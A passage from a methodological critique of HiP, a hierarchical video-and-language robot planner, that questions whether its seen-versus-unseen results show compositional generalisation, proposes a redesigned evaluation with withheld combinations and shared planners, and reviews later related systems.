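
The oracle subgoals help the baselines, which makes HiP's lead more convincing. Gato, the best of the four baselines, was given the correct next step and still completed 31.2% of the seen block tasks, while HiP completed 74.3% using its own plans.

However, the oracle removes most of the difficulty from the test of recombination. An unseen task is new in its combination of subgoals, and the oracle supplies these one at a time. "Put the green block right of the yellow block" is a familiar instruction whatever the third block is. A baseline could rely entirely on memorised responses to single subgoals and show no gap between seen and unseen tasks.

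HiP plans for itself, but its planner can't produce a gap between seen and unseen tasks by memorising the training tasks either. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to plan from general text before the experiment, so both sets of tasks were equally new to it, apart from any examples in its prompt. If its pretraining text included similar chores, that would have helped with both sets. The models that HiP trained on robot data work on one subgoal at a time, so they also rarely face a combination that is new as a whole.

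In the two HiP rows, replacing the oracle with HiP's own plans lowered the score by 6.9 points on seen block tasks and 6.8 on unseen ones. The drops were 16.8 and 16.9 on objects, and 7.0 and 6.3 in the kitchen. Planning errors were substantial but no more common on the unseen tasks, as one would expect of a planner that trained on neither set.

Another problem is that the kitchen score is the share of subtasks completed, while the blocks and objects scores count completed tasks, so HiP's 85.8% in the kitchen can't be compared directly with its 74.3% on blocks. If the subtasks succeeded independently, HiP would finish all four in about 54% of seen kitchen tasks and 49% of unseen ones, a gap of 5 or 6 points instead of 2.3. The same conversion shrinks Transformer BC's gap from 16.3 points to about 4, because Transformer BC would almost never finish a whole task.

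### What the table supports

On blocks and objects, HiP beats every system except SayCan by at least 30 points. Its lead over SayCan on seen tasks is only 7.1 points for blocks and 4.7 for objects, each with a standard error of 3.8. On unseen tasks the leads are 10.0 and 8.5 points, each a little over two standard errors. In the kitchen, HiP's 11-point lead over UniPi is well within the reported error bars.

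The table also supports the claim that HiP had no detectable loss on the unseen tasks, though the evidence is precise for blocks and objects and very loose for the kitchen. It does not support the stronger claim that HiP generalises because it recombines what its models learned. The unseen tasks may have been near-copies of seen ones, the planner never trained on the seen ones, and a policy that stored responses to single subgoals would have produced the same two columns.

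### A redesign that would decide it

A better test would keep the three environments and change the split, the comparisons and the reporting.

1. **Withhold pairs of colours from the block tasks.** Divide the ten colours into five pairs, such as pink with yellow, and remove from training every task that contains one of these pairs. That leaves 80 colour sets for training and 40 for testing, and each colour still appears with eight others. The 45 possible pairs divide into nine such groups of five, so the held-out group can change from one training run to the next.
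2. **Withhold a balanced group of kitchen sets.** With the subtasks numbered 1 to 7, the sets 3567, 1467, 1257, 1236, 2347, 1345 and 2456 contain every subtask four times and every pair of subtasks twice. Holding out these seven leaves 28 sets for training, in which every subtask and every pair is also equally common. For a harder test, the evaluators could train on the seven and test on the 28. Renumbering the subtasks gives other groups with the same balance.
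3. **Withhold pairs of objects.** Fifty-five objects make 27 separate pairs with one left over. If the sampler discards every training task that contains one of these pairs, it loses about 35% of its draws and still covers the rest of the space. The test tasks each contain at least one withheld pair.
4. **Give every system the same planners.** Each system should run with the oracle, with the frozen language model, and with a planner trained on the seen tasks. *World Action Planner* (2026) shows how to isolate one part in this way. Its vision-language baseline uses the same agent, prompts and robot controller as the full system, and leaves out only the world model's predictions and the search over actions.
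5. **Train a second copy on all combinations.** Its score on the withheld tasks shows how hard they are once they are familiar.
6. **Report whole tasks, by run.** The kitchen needs a whole-task score next to the subtask score, and each training run needs its own gap. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, four runs give a 95% interval of about 6 points either way, enough to rule out a large loss but not a small one.

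Comparing the three planners would provide most of the evidence. If HiP keeps its score on withheld combinations with the frozen language model but not with the trained planner, the score depended on the language model's general knowledge. If the score also falls with oracle subgoals, while the second copy does well on the same tasks, the video or inverse dynamics model has learned skills tied to particular combinations. If a version keeps its score with all three planners, that would be good evidence of recombination at every level.

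Withheld object pairs are the weakest part of this design. Putting a hammer in the box takes much the same movement whatever else goes in, so a new pair changes the instruction and the clutter but hardly changes the task.

### What later researchers did with HiP

The closest thing to an independent test of HiP on new combinations covers only its video model. For *RoboDreamer*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2024), one of whom had also worked on HiP, trained video models on about 70,000 real robot demonstrations of some 500 tasks and held out randomly chosen instructions. At least three people judged whether each generated video completed the task. HiP's model scored 70.3% on seen instructions and 50.1% on unseen ones. RoboDreamer, which splits an instruction into phrases such as "place water bottle" and "into bottom drawer" and generates a video that fits all of them, scored 90.1% and 81.3%.

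The 20-point drop is much larger than any of HiP's own gaps, and is what one would expect if the video model struggles to handle a new combination within a single instruction without a planner to break it up. The evidence is modest, however, because the ratings cover only about 128 samples from a little over 20 prompts. The random choice of instructions also does not guarantee that every part occurred in training, the two sets were not matched for difficulty, and no robot acted on the videos.

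*Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (Black, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2023) appeared about a month after HiP and reported a worse result on CALVIN. A system built on HiP's video model completed the first of five instructions in 8% of sequences and never completed a third instruction. The paper's own version of the same approach, which used a different video model, completed the first instruction in 56% of sequences, so much of the failure came from HiP's video model. The test used a new environment, so it measured performance in unfamiliar scenes, and it did not include HiP's language planner.

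*Video Language Planning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of HiP's authors, adds search. A vision-language model proposes several next steps, a video model generates several videos of each, and the system keeps those that seem closest to the goal. Without the model that scores progress, the system just chains a planner to a video model, much as HiP does before refinement. This version's videos showed a completed line of blocks in 8% of simulated cases, compared with 66% for the full search. The researchers judged 50 videos per method by eye, and the scores measure the plans, not their execution.

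The general arrangement is now common. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, lists a video planner with a separate inverse dynamics model as one of four current designs, alongside systems that predict video and actions together. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) still uses a vision-language model to plan subtasks, and the video-based model turns those explicit instructions into movements. A good plan still depends on the skills of the policy that carries it out. In *From Code to Action* (2025), the low-level policy of a similar hierarchy scored 0% on stacking after training only on simpler tasks that contained the necessary steps.

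Two recent systems would need a different test from HiP's. The planner in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) is a vision-language model fine-tuned on videos labelled with a goal and a sequence of segments. Unlike GPT-3.5-turbo in HiP, it could memorise those sequences, so evaluators would have to check both the planner and the policy for a gap between seen and unseen combinations. *EVO-WAM* (2026) improves a model by training it on its own generated attempts at new tasks, after checking that the videos reach the goal and that the actions match them. On three long composite tasks with a real robot, average success rose from 20.0% to 76.7%. Nobody had demonstrated those tasks, but the model had trained on generated videos of them before the second measurement, so only the 20.0% measures performance on combinations absent from its training.
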